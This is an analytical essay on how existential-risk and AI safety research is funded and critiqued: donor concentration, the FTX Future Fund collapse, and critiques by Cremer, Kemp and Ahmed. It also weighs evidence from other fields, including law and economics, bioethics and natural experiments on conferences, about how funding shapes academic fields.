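One of the most detailed critiques came from inside two of the centres, when Carla Zoe Cremer at FHI and Luke Kemp at CSER posted *Democratising Risk* in December 2021. Cremer and Kemp (2021) argue that the field grew out of a "techno-utopian approach" that combines three beliefs. Transhumanists think it would be good for people to develop into longer-lived, more capable beings. Total utilitarians judge an outcome by its total well-being, so adding happy people makes it better. Strong longtermists think that, for at least some decisions, the best choice is the one with the best effects on the very distant future.

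Together these beliefs can make a tiny reduction in risk look more important than almost anything else. Jason Matheny, later CSET's founding director, gave a low estimate of 10 million billion future people even if humanity never left Earth. If that is right, cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million would save ten billion lives on average, more than are alive today. Cremer and Kemp object that nobody can measure such small changes in risk, so the precise-looking answer depends on guesses.

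They also object to how these values enter the definition of existential risk. Bostrom's definition includes the permanent loss of humanity's potential, and he describes fulfilling that potential as reaching the highest feasible level of productivity and control over nature. A society that lived fairly and sustainably for a billion years without much new technology would therefore have suffered an existential catastrophe. Many people who want to prevent extinction would presumably be happy with that future.

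Cremer and Kemp compare citations to show how influential the approach is. By May 2021, Bostrom's papers of 2002 and 2013 had 1,046 citations between them, while a 2018 paper proposing a different framework had 24. They call the comparison imperfect, and the papers' ages explain much of the gap. Bostrom's two papers averaged about 39 citations per paper per year and the newer one about eight, so the 44-fold difference in total citations is roughly fivefold by this measure. Some of the people citing Bostrom were also disagreeing with him, as Cremer and Kemp do.

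Cremer and Kemp's most specific charge is that the approach favours building dangerous technology carefully over not building it. They cite *The Precipice*, in which Toby Ord ranks AI as the largest risk of the coming century but recommends research on making it safe rather than halting its development. Researchers on biological risks are more willing to recommend bans, and Cremer and Kemp suspect that the difference reflects a wish for advanced AI. Another explanation is that officials already know how to restrict a dangerous laboratory experiment. The field has also changed since they wrote. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which had received money from technology entrepreneurs, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems.

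### What the donations show

Cremer and Kemp give these figures in a footnote, as an indication of where the field's money came from and not as a full account:

| Recipient or subject | Donor | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, initial donation | Elon Musk | $10 million |
| Future of Life Institute, AI safety programme | Vitalik Buterin, who made his fortune in cryptocurrency | $25 million |
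| FHI | Open Philanthropy | Over $14 million |
| CSET, launch grant | Open Philanthropy | $55 million |
| Risks from AI, all grants to December 2021 | Open Philanthropy | $196 million |
| Biosecurity and pandemics, all grants to December 2021 | Open Philanthropy | $99 million |
| Global catastrophic risks, all grants to December 2021 | Open Philanthropy | Over $37 million |

The last three rows total about $332 million, but not all of that money paid for research on existential risk. Cremer and Kemp acknowledge this for the AI grants. Open Philanthropy had awarded CSET more than $100 million by then. If it classed those grants under AI, about half of the money in the AI row went to a single centre with a much broader interest in technology and security.

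The footnote also leaves out donors who do not fit the pattern. The Leverhulme Trust, whose wealth came from soap, had promised £10 million for the Cambridge centre on AI, and the European Research Council had awarded FHI €2 million. The list is good evidence that a few technology fortunes were very important to the field, but it does not give their share of total funding, which would require counting public and university money too.

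Donors did not invent the ideas that Cremer and Kemp criticise, since Bostrom published his main early papers in 2002 and 2003, before FHI existed. But donors could have helped those ideas spread by funding people who held them. Cremer and Kemp observe that Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, expressed similar views in his essays. One would expect this whether Open Philanthropy chose researchers for their opinions or simply found their arguments convincing.

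A common defence of accepting money from technology donors is that hardly anyone else would fund the work. CSER narrowly missed a large public grant in its early years, and FHI took on less relevant projects to bring in money. For some researchers, the realistic alternative to a technology donor was therefore no post, or a post studying something else. This is a good argument against refusing the money, but it does not resolve the concern about selection, since a donor's preferences matter most when applicants have no other source of funding.

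### A narrow group of researchers

Cremer and Kemp describe the field as unrepresentative in class, income, ideology, nationality and several other respects, and as dominated at its highest levels by analytic moral philosophers. The main centres are in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area. Publication counts support part of their description, since most authors are men and most publications come from the United States and Britain.

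The evidence on beliefs is weaker. Cremer and Kemp cite a survey in which 23.6% of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. They also cite a 2007 survey of 760 members of a transhumanist association, 90% of whom were men. These figures suggest that the techno-utopian approach is unusual, but neither was a survey of existential-risk researchers' beliefs. Most researchers in the field could reject Bostrom's ethics and still use his definition out of habit. An anonymous survey of the centres' past and present staff would be a better test.

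Cremer and Kemp concede that an unrepresentative view is not necessarily wrong. A group of similar people can correctly calculate how much soot would block out the sun, and a reader who doubts the answer should check the calculation. Cremer and Kemp's argument is stronger when researchers recommend policies. If a philosopher advises a government to accept some danger from AI for a richer future, better physics or computer science cannot settle whether ordinary people should bear that danger. The field had this kind of access to power by 2021, since a report by the United Nations Secretary-General mentioned existential risk and Britain's prime minister had cited Ord.

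Their first proposal is to separate four subjects: the ethics of extinction, the ethics of different possible societies, the causes of global catastrophe, and the causes of extinction. A volcanologist could then estimate how an eruption would affect food supplies without deciding how much future people matter. They also want researchers to state their moral assumptions and borrow methods from disaster research, which covers people's exposure and vulnerability as well as the hazard itself. These changes would be easy to make, and a utilitarian could accept them.

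The proposals about democracy would require more of the field. Cremer and Kemp want researchers with more varied outlooks, and they want assemblies of ordinary citizens to consider policies before governments adopt them. They rely partly on work by the economists Lu Hong and Scott Page, who found that a varied group of problem-solvers can outperform a group of individually better ones. In Hong and Page's model, everyone agrees on what counts as a better solution, whereas people arguing about whether a future without new technology would be a catastrophe do not. An assembly could still tell a government which risks its citizens will accept, though someone would have to organise it and pay for it.

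Cremer and Kemp propose surprisingly little about funding, given how much they say about billionaires. They call for the field to avoid conflicts of interest but do not suggest a different way to pay for it.

### How the centres treated their critics

Some centres kept their critics or publicised their work, which one would not expect if donors were suppressing dissent. Kemp was still at CSER in March 2023, when he and colleagues there wrote about the future of the field in *Exploring Futures for the Science of Global Risk* (Beard, Cooke and colleagues, 2023). In September 2024 Cremer and Kemp republished their critique, *Democratising Risk*, as a chapter of *An Anthology of Global Risk*, alongside work by other CSER researchers (Cremer and Kemp, 2024). The highlights of this version include the claim that the approach suits elites "who are also contributing to existential risk". The Global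 Priorities Institute also advertised David Thorstad's paper arguing against the claim that reducing these risks has astronomical value.

These cases show that criticism was possible, but not how many people kept quiet. When the two authors first posted their paper, they said that some colleagues had feared it would make funding harder to get, and that they did not know whether the fear was justified. A researcher on a two-year contract has reason to be careful even if no donor would punish her. CSER had several funders, so Kemp's experience may be a poor guide to centres with only one.

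### Ahmed's study of AI safety

In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton asked how people come to share the field's ideas. They treated AI safety researchers and their supporters as an epistemic community, a group with common values and ways of producing knowledge. They studied four of its activities: online forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions.

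They illustrate the process with an imaginary computer science student who joins a reading group and reads *Superintelligence*. She finds forums where people debate the future of AI, takes a job building language models, and reads safety research on the forums in her spare time. No one makes her adopt a belief, but the same community supplies her friends, her reading and her idea of a good career. The surveys in which people credited student groups and Bostrom's writing with changing their careers suggest that this route is realistic.

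A prize competition can work in a similar way. The organisers choose a question, announce what a good answer would look like and reward the best entries. Someone who doubts that the question makes sense has little reason to enter, so the entries may suggest more agreement than exists. This is true of prizes in any field, so it would be helpful to compare whether AI safety prizes attract a narrower range of views than prizes in, say, cryptography.

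The study has no such comparison. Ahmed and her colleagues examined activities that the community uses to spread its ideas and found that they did so. This evidence shows how the community operates, but not whether it is more closed than other young research communities or how many of its members would have reached the same conclusions alone. The student in the example might already have been worried about AI when she joined the reading group.

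In an interview for Hendrix (2024), *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Ahmed also said that some computer science professors had accepted money that released them from teaching for a term, and had regarded it as an ordinary grant without looking into the donor's aims. She and her colleagues had also seen forum users advise one another not to mention a project's connection with effective altruism, she said. Jacob Metcalf, who co-edited the journal issue containing the study, added that non-profits close to the movement spend $10 million a year on fellowships in the United States Congress, but gave no source for the figure.

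If professors did not know or care what their donor believed, the grants may have had little effect on their opinions, but could still have affected which topics they studied. Disclosure is the easiest remedy for the problem Ahmed describes. Medical journals routinely ask authors to state who funded their work, and AI safety forums and journals could do the same with almost no effort.

The critics are also a close community. Metcalf and his co-editor told Hendrix that contributors to the issue had reviewed one another's papers, because earlier reviewers elsewhere had found some of the work too negative or too general. Existential-risk researchers have a similar problem when former colleagues referee their papers. The reviewing arrangement does not refute Ahmed, just as a shared outlook does not refute Bostrom.

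Bareis, Ackerl and Heil examined the field's claims more directly by reviewing 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. They found many bold claims with too little support, including speculative calculations of the chance of catastrophe. They also found that the discussion was fragmented, which is in some tension with the idea that a single community has taught everyone to think alike. Ahmed has since begun interviewing alignment researchers about their work, and UC Santa Cruz (2025) advertised a talk on her preliminary findings. Those interviews could help explain how people with the same donors come to disagree.

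### How a funder redraws a field

*Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* (Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott, 2025) has the largest set of interviews. Between 2016 and 2021, 46 were held with people in effective altruism, existential-risk research and transhumanism in the San Francisco area, Oxford, Cambridge and London, and 15 later ones were about AI safety. Apolline Taillandier works at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, so this too is partly a study of the field from within one of its centres.

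Taillandier and her co-authors argue that effective altruists change fields by bringing their own measures to them. Their clearest example is from global health, where specialists use the term "neglected tropical diseases" for a group that gets less attention than HIV, tuberculosis and malaria. In 2015 Max Dalton, who later ran the Centre for Effective Altruism, included those three in the same calculation because they were underfunded too. Donors who used his definition would compare, and perhaps fund, a different set of charities, even if the specialists didn't change their minds.

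Some interviewees had doubts about this confidence. One asked how far "a smart but non-expert person" could get by reading, and another remarked that everybody who had championed the movement's main causes was self-taught. The interviewers also found two rival ideas of philanthropy, betting on radical breakthroughs and pursuing steady, measurable progress. Donors who disagree about this will want different research, so even people in the same movement may fund a variety of work.

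Global health also has a regular supply of results, which existential-risk research lacks. In 2012 the charity Giving What We Can revised its estimate of the value of deworming tablets after reviewers found errors in the figures behind it. A donor who overestimates the danger of an engineered pandemic may never get a comparable correction. Independent criticism therefore matters more in existential-risk research than in global health, and it is a greater problem if critics depend on the same donor.

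### When the FTX Future Fund collapsed

In 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Foundation set up the Future Fund, which soon became a major source of money for people working on the long-term future. FTX, his cryptocurrency exchange, went bankrupt that November. The fund's staff resigned and warned that it probably could not pay many of the grants it had promised. The collapse was unusually fast, since a university or foundation that plans to stop funding a subject normally gives notice.

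Losing a grant harms some researchers much more than others. A professor whose grant paid for teaching relief has to give her lectures again and loses a term of research, while a postdoctoral researcher whose grant paid her salary loses her job and perhaps her right to stay in the country. The Future Fund had paid for teaching relief, so some of its university money went to people who would keep their jobs without it.

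Open Philanthropy invited grantees who had lost funding to apply to it instead. Because much less money was now available overall, it also paused most new commitments in its work on AI, biological risks and building the effective altruism movement while it reconsidered its standards. A single failure therefore made it harder for other researchers to get money from the largest remaining donor, at least for a time. Grantees who replaced their lost funding with Open Philanthropy's became more dependent on it.

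It is unclear which university projects never recovered their money. Finding out would require comparing the fund's list of promises with what each recipient received and who paid for the work afterwards. The field as a whole clearly survived. Ahmed recalled asking her colleagues in 2022 why their study would matter if the community had dissolved a year later, and by 2024 she thought it was larger than ever. But particular groups can close even as the field grows, because a new donor's gift to an AI laboratory does not replace a volcanologist's lost funding.

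### Who pays now

Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025, so a count of the field's donors could include it twice by mistake. Counting Good Ventures separately would also be a mistake, since Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna set up both organisations and their fortune has supplied most of the money. Intermediaries can also cause double counting. A laboratory may list BERI as a supporter, although that charity's money came largely from Jaan Tallinn and Open Philanthropy.

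In *Ozzie Gooen's Shortform*, Gooen says Open Philanthropy provides the large majority of funding for most effective altruist activity, and complains that its relationship with the movement needs explaining. Effective altruist activity includes much more than existential-risk research. For AI safety, Longterm Wiki says Coefficient Giving provides about 60% of external funding. The wiki is a weak source because its uncited percentages may be a language model's guesses, but the figure is useful for illustrating what such a share would mean.

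One way to measure concentration is to square each donor's share, add the squares and divide one by the sum. Three equal donors give a result of three. If one donor provides 60% and forty others provide 1% each, the result is about 2.7, so funding is slightly more concentrated by this measure than with three equal donors. The forty small donors would also offer little protection, because if the large one left, each would have to give two and a half times as much to keep total funding the same.

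Public money has become easier to find for AI than for the rest of the field. In July 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million research fund whose partners included Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. Taillandier and her co-authors report that Open Philanthropy joined a British government department in 2024 in a £5 million programme on better ways to conduct and support research. A centre that receives a grant from a joint programme gains a public supporter, but part of the money may still come from one of its existing donors.

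Funding from AI companies creates a more obvious conflict of interest than funding from foundations, since researchers may conclude that a company should not release its product. GovAI refuses money from private companies for this reason, though it accepts money from Coefficient Giving. Academics who refuse company money still generally need the companies to give them access if they want to study the most advanced systems. Less than a decade ago, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a university could afford the handful of chips needed to train a language model.

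Universities are easy to overlook as funders because they seldom announce what they spend. They pay the professors at CHAI, and students on CSER's master's course bring in fees at Cambridge. CSER has also raised money from Templeton, the Isaac Newton Trust and the Future of Life Institute, so its funding base is broader than FHI's was in its last years. GovAI and CSET have grown much larger with Coefficient Giving's support. The field now has more kinds of funder than it did in 2005, and work on AI has gained the most from them. But there is no good evidence that the largest donor's share has fallen, and the roughly $1 billion that Coefficient Giving expected to allocate in 2026 could well increase it.

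## Evidence from other fields: case histories, natural experiments and trials

Foundations and universities tried to build new academic fields long before FHI opened, and historians and economists have studied some of these attempts much more closely than anyone has studied the existential-risk centres. *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (Muehlhauser, 2017) collects histories of such attempts for Open Philanthropy, which was considering how to build up research on the risks of advanced AI.

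### Histories of fields that grew

Muehlhauser began with existing collections of philanthropic achievements and asked colleagues for suggestions. He chose cases that resembled AI safety as it stood in 2016 and that had good written sources. He examined bioethics fairly thoroughly and the other cases quickly, and he warns several times that his impressions may be wrong.

His main conclusion is that funders have already tried most of the obvious methods, and that these often work. For an academic field, the obvious methods are workshops, conferences, fellowships, courses, professorships, centres and calls for research proposals. The fields differed much more in who paid for them and what else was happening at the time than in the methods used.

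| Field | Who paid | What else may explain the result |
|---|---|---|
| Bioethics | Foundations and public agencies, roughly $10–20 million by the end of the 1970s | American doctors had neglected medical ethics |
| Geriatrics in the United States | A fairly small number of funders, including the Hartford Foundation ($451 million by 2012) | The population was ageing, and the specialty already had journals and societies |
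| Neoliberal economics | Businesses and wealthy individuals | The ideas benefited the people paying, and the economic crises of the 1970s discredited the alternatives |
| American environmentalism | Mostly small donors, with early help from foundations | Public concern rose sharply in the late 1960s |
| Cryonics and molecular nanotechnology (both stayed small) | Largely philanthropists | Neighbouring scientists were hostile, and the claims may not be feasible |

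Most of these fields succeeded, which makes it hard to learn how often the methods work. Suppose 50 foundations each paid for conferences and fellowships in a new field, and ten of the fields grew. A historian who studied only those ten would find conferences and fellowships in all of them, although the success rate was one in five. If ten out of 50 similar fields also grew without that help, the foundations' money made no difference. Muehlhauser made this problem worse by starting from collections of philanthropic achievements, which contain few failures.

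Bioethics is the closest of Muehlhauser's cases to a field built around centres. The Rockefeller Foundation helped pay for the Hastings Center, which hired researchers, ran workshops and started what soon became the field's leading journal. The Kennedy Foundation paid for a second institute, which opened at Georgetown in 1971 and had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students within three years. Muehlhauser thinks bioethics would have grown much more slowly without its early donors, though he says it is hard to be sure.

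Robert Baker's 2013 history of the field, which Muehlhauser quotes at length, gives a reason to doubt that money was enough. From 1903 until the 1970s, the American Medical Association left individual doctors to interpret medical ethics. When new treatments and research scandals raised difficult questions, American officials had to look outside the profession for advice. In 1972, none of the 94 medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics, but 84% of schools required one in medical ethics or bioethics by 1984. European medical societies had kept their authority over medical ethics, and bioethicists had much less influence there. If Baker is right, the same foundations could have funded the same centres in Britain or the Netherlands and achieved far less.

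Existential-risk research resembles the American case in that no established profession claimed the study of extinction as a whole. But volcanologists and epidemiologists are still the recognised authorities on their own hazards, much as European doctors were on medical ethics.

The two fields that stayed small are cryonics, which preserves people at low temperatures in the hope of reviving them later, and molecular nanotechnology, which proposes tiny machines that could build objects atom by atom. Early advocates of both sought popular attention before doing much technical work, and they dismissed scientists in the closest fields. Those scientists responded by trying to exclude them. According to one cryonicist, who may be biased, specialists in low-temperature biology changed their society's bylaws to keep cryonicists out.

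Muehlhauser is very unsure whether any of this slowed either field, because doubts about the basic claims might fully explain the slow growth. Popular attention can also help. FHI's income rose substantially after *Superintelligence* became a bestseller. Bostrom had been publishing academic papers on the subject for more than a decade by then, which may have made the book harder for other scholars to dismiss.

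### Law and economics

The history of law and economics, which applies economic reasoning to legal rules, is unusually informative because researchers later measured the effect of one of its programmes. Muehlhauser's account relies mainly on Steven Teles's 2008 book *The Rise of the Conservative Legal Movement*. The field began at the University of Chicago in the 1940s and 1950s, and Teles gives much of the credit for its early spread to one organiser, Henry Manne.

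Manne raised money for seminars that taught economics to law professors over several weeks. He also founded the first law-school centre for law and economics, initially at Miami, and ran conferences, courses for federal judges and a fellowship that helped economics students take law degrees. Of the 33 fellows, 16 got academic posts, mostly in law schools, but this is another list of placements without a comparison group.

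Manne's seminars for law professors avoided the main bottleneck at the existential-risk centres, the need for a host department to create posts, because the professors already had permanent jobs. They could return to their law schools, write about contracts or bankruptcy in a new way and teach the method to their students.

In the early 1980s the John M. Olin Foundation, a conservative grant-maker that had learned about the subject from Manne, began funding programmes at leading law schools. Once Chicago, Yale and Harvard had them, other schools felt pressure to keep up. Between 1986 and 1989 eight more schools started programmes: Penn, Stanford, Berkeley, Virginia, Columbia, Duke, Georgetown and Toronto. Frickel and Gross would expect this to help the movement, because each programme gave it another place to recruit.

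Olin and other conservative foundations spent at least $4.45 million on law and economics between 1985 and 1989. That is a little over $9 million in 2017 prices, or about a sixth of CSET's launch grant. The foundations achieved a lot with this money partly because the law schools already had professors, students and journals.

The subject might have spread without them, though perhaps more slowly. Douglas Baird, later dean of Chicago's law school, remembered how easy it was to write something revolutionary. He said some of his articles went from first idea to acceptance by a major law review in four days. Ambitious young scholars had a good reason to take up the subject whether or not a foundation was paying.

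The same movement's early public-interest law firms were a failure. Conservative donors spent millions of dollars on them, but the firms worked region by region and grew close to local businesses, which tended to abandon their free-market principles when government intervention was profitable. In 1980 Michael Horowitz wrote a highly critical report on the firms for another conservative donor, the Scaife Foundation. Several foundations moved their money, and a later group of firms, organised around legal principles, won important cases at the Supreme Court.

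This is better evidence than a single success story because many of the donors and aims stayed the same while the strategy changed. But Republican presidents had appointed many new judges by the time the later firms were at work, so those firms would probably have won more often even with the old strategy.

### Judges before and after a course

By 1990, 40% of federal judges, including future Supreme Court justices Ruth Bader Ginsburg and Clarence Thomas, had attended one of Manne's courses. The training lasted two to three weeks, according to *This Little-Known Libertarian Training School Is Making Federal Judges More Conservative*, an article in the left-wing magazine In These Times. Manne said the training had diffuse effects and did not directly influence how judges decided cases.

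Ash, Chen and Naidu (2026) tested this claim in *Ideas Have Consequences*. They obtained the attendance records from George Mason University and, as The Intercept (2018) reported, matched them to 380,000 federal appeals court cases and a million criminal sentences in the lower courts. Almost half of all federal judges took the course between 1976 and 1999.

Ash and his co-authors compared each judge's decisions before and after the course. Simply comparing judges who attended with those who did not would have been misleading, since conservative judges might have been keener to go. They also allowed for changes that affected every judge in the same region in the same year, so a general shift in how judges ruled would not count as an effect of the course.

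Ash and colleagues found that after the course, judges used more economic language in their opinions and made more conservative decisions in economic cases. The judges ruled against regulatory agencies more often, favoured weaker enforcement of competition law, and imposed more and longer prison sentences. A chart in an earlier version of the paper showed that votes against labour and environmental agencies rose suddenly after judges attended.

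The main weakness is that judges chose when to apply. A judge might have applied because he was becoming more sympathetic to free markets, in which case his rulings might have changed without the course. The admissions process makes this explanation less likely. The course usually had more applicants than places and admitted judges in the order they applied, so some presumably had to wait. If a change of outlook had caused both the application and the new rulings, some of the change in rulings should have appeared before the course began.

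The evidence on sentence length is weaker. In a draft, Ash, Chen and Naidu (2017) estimated that judges who had taken the course gave sentences that were 20%, or ten months, longer after the Supreme Court gave judges more discretion in *United States v. Booker*. That ruling came in 2005, at least five years after the last courses in the study, so the estimate must depend partly on comparing judges who attended with judges who did not. The two groups may have differed in other ways.

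The study is good evidence that a short course can change how people in powerful jobs do their work. It does not show that courses bring people into a new field, because the judges stayed in the same profession.

### A trial at Harvard

People who already want to work together often go to the same events, so it is hard to tell from a guest list whether a meeting led to new collaborations. Boudreau, Brady and colleagues (2017) avoided this problem in *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations* by randomly assigning attendees to rooms.

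Harvard offered up to $800,000 in grants for new medical uses of advanced imaging, and applicants had to attend one of three evening events in early 2012. The organisers randomly assigned the 402 participants to rooms of 28 to 43 people. For 45 minutes, half the people in each room stood beside posters describing their ideas while the others walked round and talked to them, and then they swapped. Afterwards everyone received a booklet with the posters and contact details of all the participants. People in different rooms could therefore learn about each other, but had not had the same chance to talk as people in the same room.

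Of the 6,702 pairs who shared a room, 19 later applied for a grant together. About 11 would have done so at the rate of pairs who were in different rooms on the same night (33 out of 19,962). Sharing a room therefore increased a pair's chance of applying together by about 75%, from 0.16% to 0.28%.

That estimate rests on about eight extra pairs, and slides on the trial published by the Innovation Growth Lab include the same caution. The basic result is statistically significant only at the 10% level. Boudreau and colleagues report a 95% confidence interval of 4% to 112%, which is puzzling because an interval that excludes zero normally means the result is significant at the 5% level. The effect and standard error in their table imply a wider range, from a decrease of about 10% to an increase of about 160%.

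The results also differed greatly depending on whether the two people worked in the same clinical area, such as cancer or neurology. The paper's percentages imply that about 1.3% of same-area pairs applied together if they had shared a room, and 0.4% if they had not. For pairs in different areas, the figure was about 0.14% in both cases. Meeting seems to have increased joint applications only among people whose work was already similar. This too could be partly luck, since only 20 same-area pairs applied together.

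Boudreau and his co-authors did not follow the teams long enough to count their publications. Reviewers gave similar scores to applications from pairs who had shared a room and pairs who had not, so there is no sign that the meetings led to better proposals. Most participants also chose partners from outside the event, as about two-thirds of the applications included only one person who had attended.

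### The conference that Hurricane Isaac cancelled

At an ordinary conference, people can talk to whomever they like, and nobody has to apply for a grant afterwards. The American Political Science Association cancelled its 2012 meeting in New Orleans less than 48 hours before it was due to begin on 30 August, because Hurricane Isaac was approaching. The cancellation gave economists a rare chance to measure what such a conference achieves, since the association had already published a programme showing who was due to take part.

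Campos, Lopez de Leon and McQuillin (2018), in *Lost in the Storm*, used the 2009 to 2012 programmes of this meeting and a similar one, the Midwest Political Science Association's annual meeting, which listed 17,467 academics in total. They checked whether each academic later wrote a paper with anyone else at the same meeting, other than co-authors of the paper they were presenting. The Midwest meeting took place as usual in April 2012, so it showed how collaboration was changing among political scientists generally.

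The cancellation reduced the share of people who later wrote with another participant by 2.4 percentage points, or about 16%. By a simpler calculation, it kept about 76 pairs among the roughly 4,200 people on the programme from working together. Most of the lost collaborations were between people at different universities, as one would expect, since colleagues in the same department can meet without travelling to a conference.

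The cancellation had no detectable effect on how much people published. Campos and colleagues estimate that it reduced output by 0.01 papers per person over two years, with a margin of error of about 0.04 either way. Some people may have found other co-authors, although the evidence for this is weak. Holding the conference might still have improved the quality of the papers. When two people listed for the cancelled meeting published together, their work appeared in journals ranked, on average, five places lower than the work of pairs from meetings that took place.

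Sharing a room seemed to matter at Harvard, but Campos and her co-authors found no such effect for people assigned to the same conference session. This may be because people at a session mostly listen to talks, while the Harvard events made them discuss each other's ideas. The estimate is also imprecise. Normally 1.8% of participants later wrote with someone from their own session, and the data are consistent with a fall of about one percentage point, or more than half of those collaborations.

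Lopez de Leon and McQuillin (2020), in *The Role of Conferences on the Pathway to Academic Impact*, used the same cancellation to study citations. They followed 29,142 conference papers and found that those from the cancelled meeting were about three percentage points less likely to have been cited within two years, and about five points less likely within four. After four years, 14.5% of these papers had been cited, so by this estimate attending would have increased a paper's chance of being cited by nearly 40%.

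The study's other estimates vary a lot. When Lopez de Leon and McQuillin compared papers by the same author, the two-year effect rose from about three points to eight. When they compared only papers with similar authors and institutions, the effect was statistically significant only if they also compared papers by the same author. The benefits were clearest for people with low or intermediate experience. Their extra citations did not come mainly from others on the conference programme, which suggests that presenting helped more by getting them to finish or improve the paper than by advertising it.

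Both studies cover thousands of people but only one cancelled conference, so anything else unusual about that meeting could look like an effect of the cancellation. For example, 1,109 academics had signed a petition to boycott it because Louisiana did not recognise same-sex marriages. The researchers checked this and found no sign that the boycott had distorted the comparison. The association's job interviews were also due to take place at the meeting, and it is harder to rule out an effect from losing them. The citation study does not independently confirm the collaboration study, because both use the same event and share two authors.

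Two studies that Campos and her co-authors discuss provide some independent support. Chai and Freeman (2017) compared people who attended the Gordon Research Conferences, a series of small scientific meetings, with similar people who did not, and also concluded that conferences encourage collaboration. Their comparison is more exposed to selection bias because attendance was voluntary. Blau and colleagues (2010) ran a randomised trial of a mentoring workshop for female assistant professors of economics and found that it increased participants' publications and success with grants. This is the most encouraging result for a field short of supervisors, because a few senior people at a brief workshop apparently made a lasting difference to junior ones.

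### Centres and grants

Centres bring people together for years, so studies of a single evening or conference may greatly understate their effect. Natural experiments suggest that lasting contact matters. Lopez de Leon and McQuillin cite work by Christian Catalini, who found that scientists' location on a campus affected whom they collaborated with. They also cite Fabian Waldinger's study of German university departments that lost eminent scientists under the Nazis. Doctoral students in those departments later had less successful careers, which is good evidence that senior researchers are hard to replace. But neither study separates the benefit of a centre from that of having good colleagues nearby.

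Susan Biancani and colleagues studied centres directly in *Superstars in the Making?* (2018), using records of Stanford's faculty. Such a study has to separate what a centre does for its members from the fact that it may attract people who were about to do well anyway. Comparing the same professor before and after she joins removes lasting differences in talent, but she may have joined because she had just had a promising idea. Stanford's professors also had jobs in ordinary departments, so even a perfect estimate for them would not show what a centre does for a postdoctoral researcher whose only job is there.

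Economists have also studied the terms on which scientists are funded, which bears on Sandberg's view that long funding is worth more than large funding. In *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso compared biomedical researchers at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute with accomplished scientists who relied on grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American government's medical research agency. The institute, an American charity, funds people for several years, gives them great freedom and tolerates early failure. The NIH had shorter review cycles and expected specific results.

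After adjusting for the scientists' earlier records, Azoulay and his co-authors estimated that the Hughes researchers published 39% more papers and nearly twice as many that ranked in the top 1% by citations. They also had more flops, which is consistent with taking more risks. However, the charity tries to pick people who are about to do exceptional work, and adjusting for past publications cannot fully account for that. It also gives them money and prestige, so the study cannot show how much of the difference came from its patience.

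In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), Kyle Myers examined how scientists respond when the NIH reserves grant money for a particular topic. He concluded that it takes a lot of money to get scientists to change their research topics even slightly. He also found that targeted grants tended to attract productive scientists, which may be enough to make up for the extra cost. These scientists could often apply for other grants on their usual topics, so it might be cheaper to attract researchers with fewer options.

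### What carries over to existential risk

Law and economics spread partly by teaching people who already had secure jobs, including judges. Existential-risk centres could do the same with, for example, a two-week course for professors of public health, which would require no new posts and very little administration. Judges can use economics in their next case, but a professor who takes up human extinction may find that her department does not value the work. If Myers is right, she would also need substantial funding to change direction. A course might work better if it helped professors apply their existing research to extreme cases, such as a pandemic much worse than COVID-19.

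A field without its own department can still be taught in other departments. The Hartford Foundation worked with its grantees to get questions about older patients into medical licensing exams, which gave medical schools a reason to teach geriatrics. Nobody needs a licence to study existential risk, so centres don't have an equally powerful tool, but they could offer a few lectures to an engineering or public-health course that already has students and a permanent lecturer.

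The studies of meetings give more support to conferences within a subject than to workshops that bring different fields together. When the political scientists' conference did not take place, researchers who shared a subject but worked at different universities lost the most. People who study food supplies after a nuclear war are in a similar position, so an annual conference might help them. There is much less evidence that meetings produce collaborations between, say, volcanologists and lawyers, which CSER's workshops often try to encourage. At Harvard, even doctors in different clinical areas seem to have gained nothing from sharing a room. However, CSER's participants often spent two days working on a shared question, rather than 90 minutes looking at posters.

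The field could run its own version of the Harvard trial, but one event would probably be too small. The Center for Human-Compatible AI invited about 250 people to its 2026 workshop. If they all came and the organisers divided them at random among eight rooms, about 3,800 pairs would share a room. At the Harvard rates, about six of those pairs would collaborate if sharing a room made no difference and about 11 if it did. Chance could easily hide a difference that small. Pooling five or six such events would help, and the organisers would only need to randomise the rooms and check later who had written papers together.

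It is harder to know whether those papers reduced the risk of extinction. Ash and his co-authors could count rulings, and Lopez de Leon and McQuillin could count citations. A centre can count publications and policy changes, but if no catastrophe occurs, nobody will be able to tell whether its work was the reason.

Teles thinks conservative legal donors did well partly because they didn't insist on measuring everything. They gave money to people they trusted, accepted vague goals and waited decades for results. Donors to existential-risk research have often worked similarly, but the legal donors could at least see that their first law firms were not winning important cases, and they had Horowitz's report to explain why.
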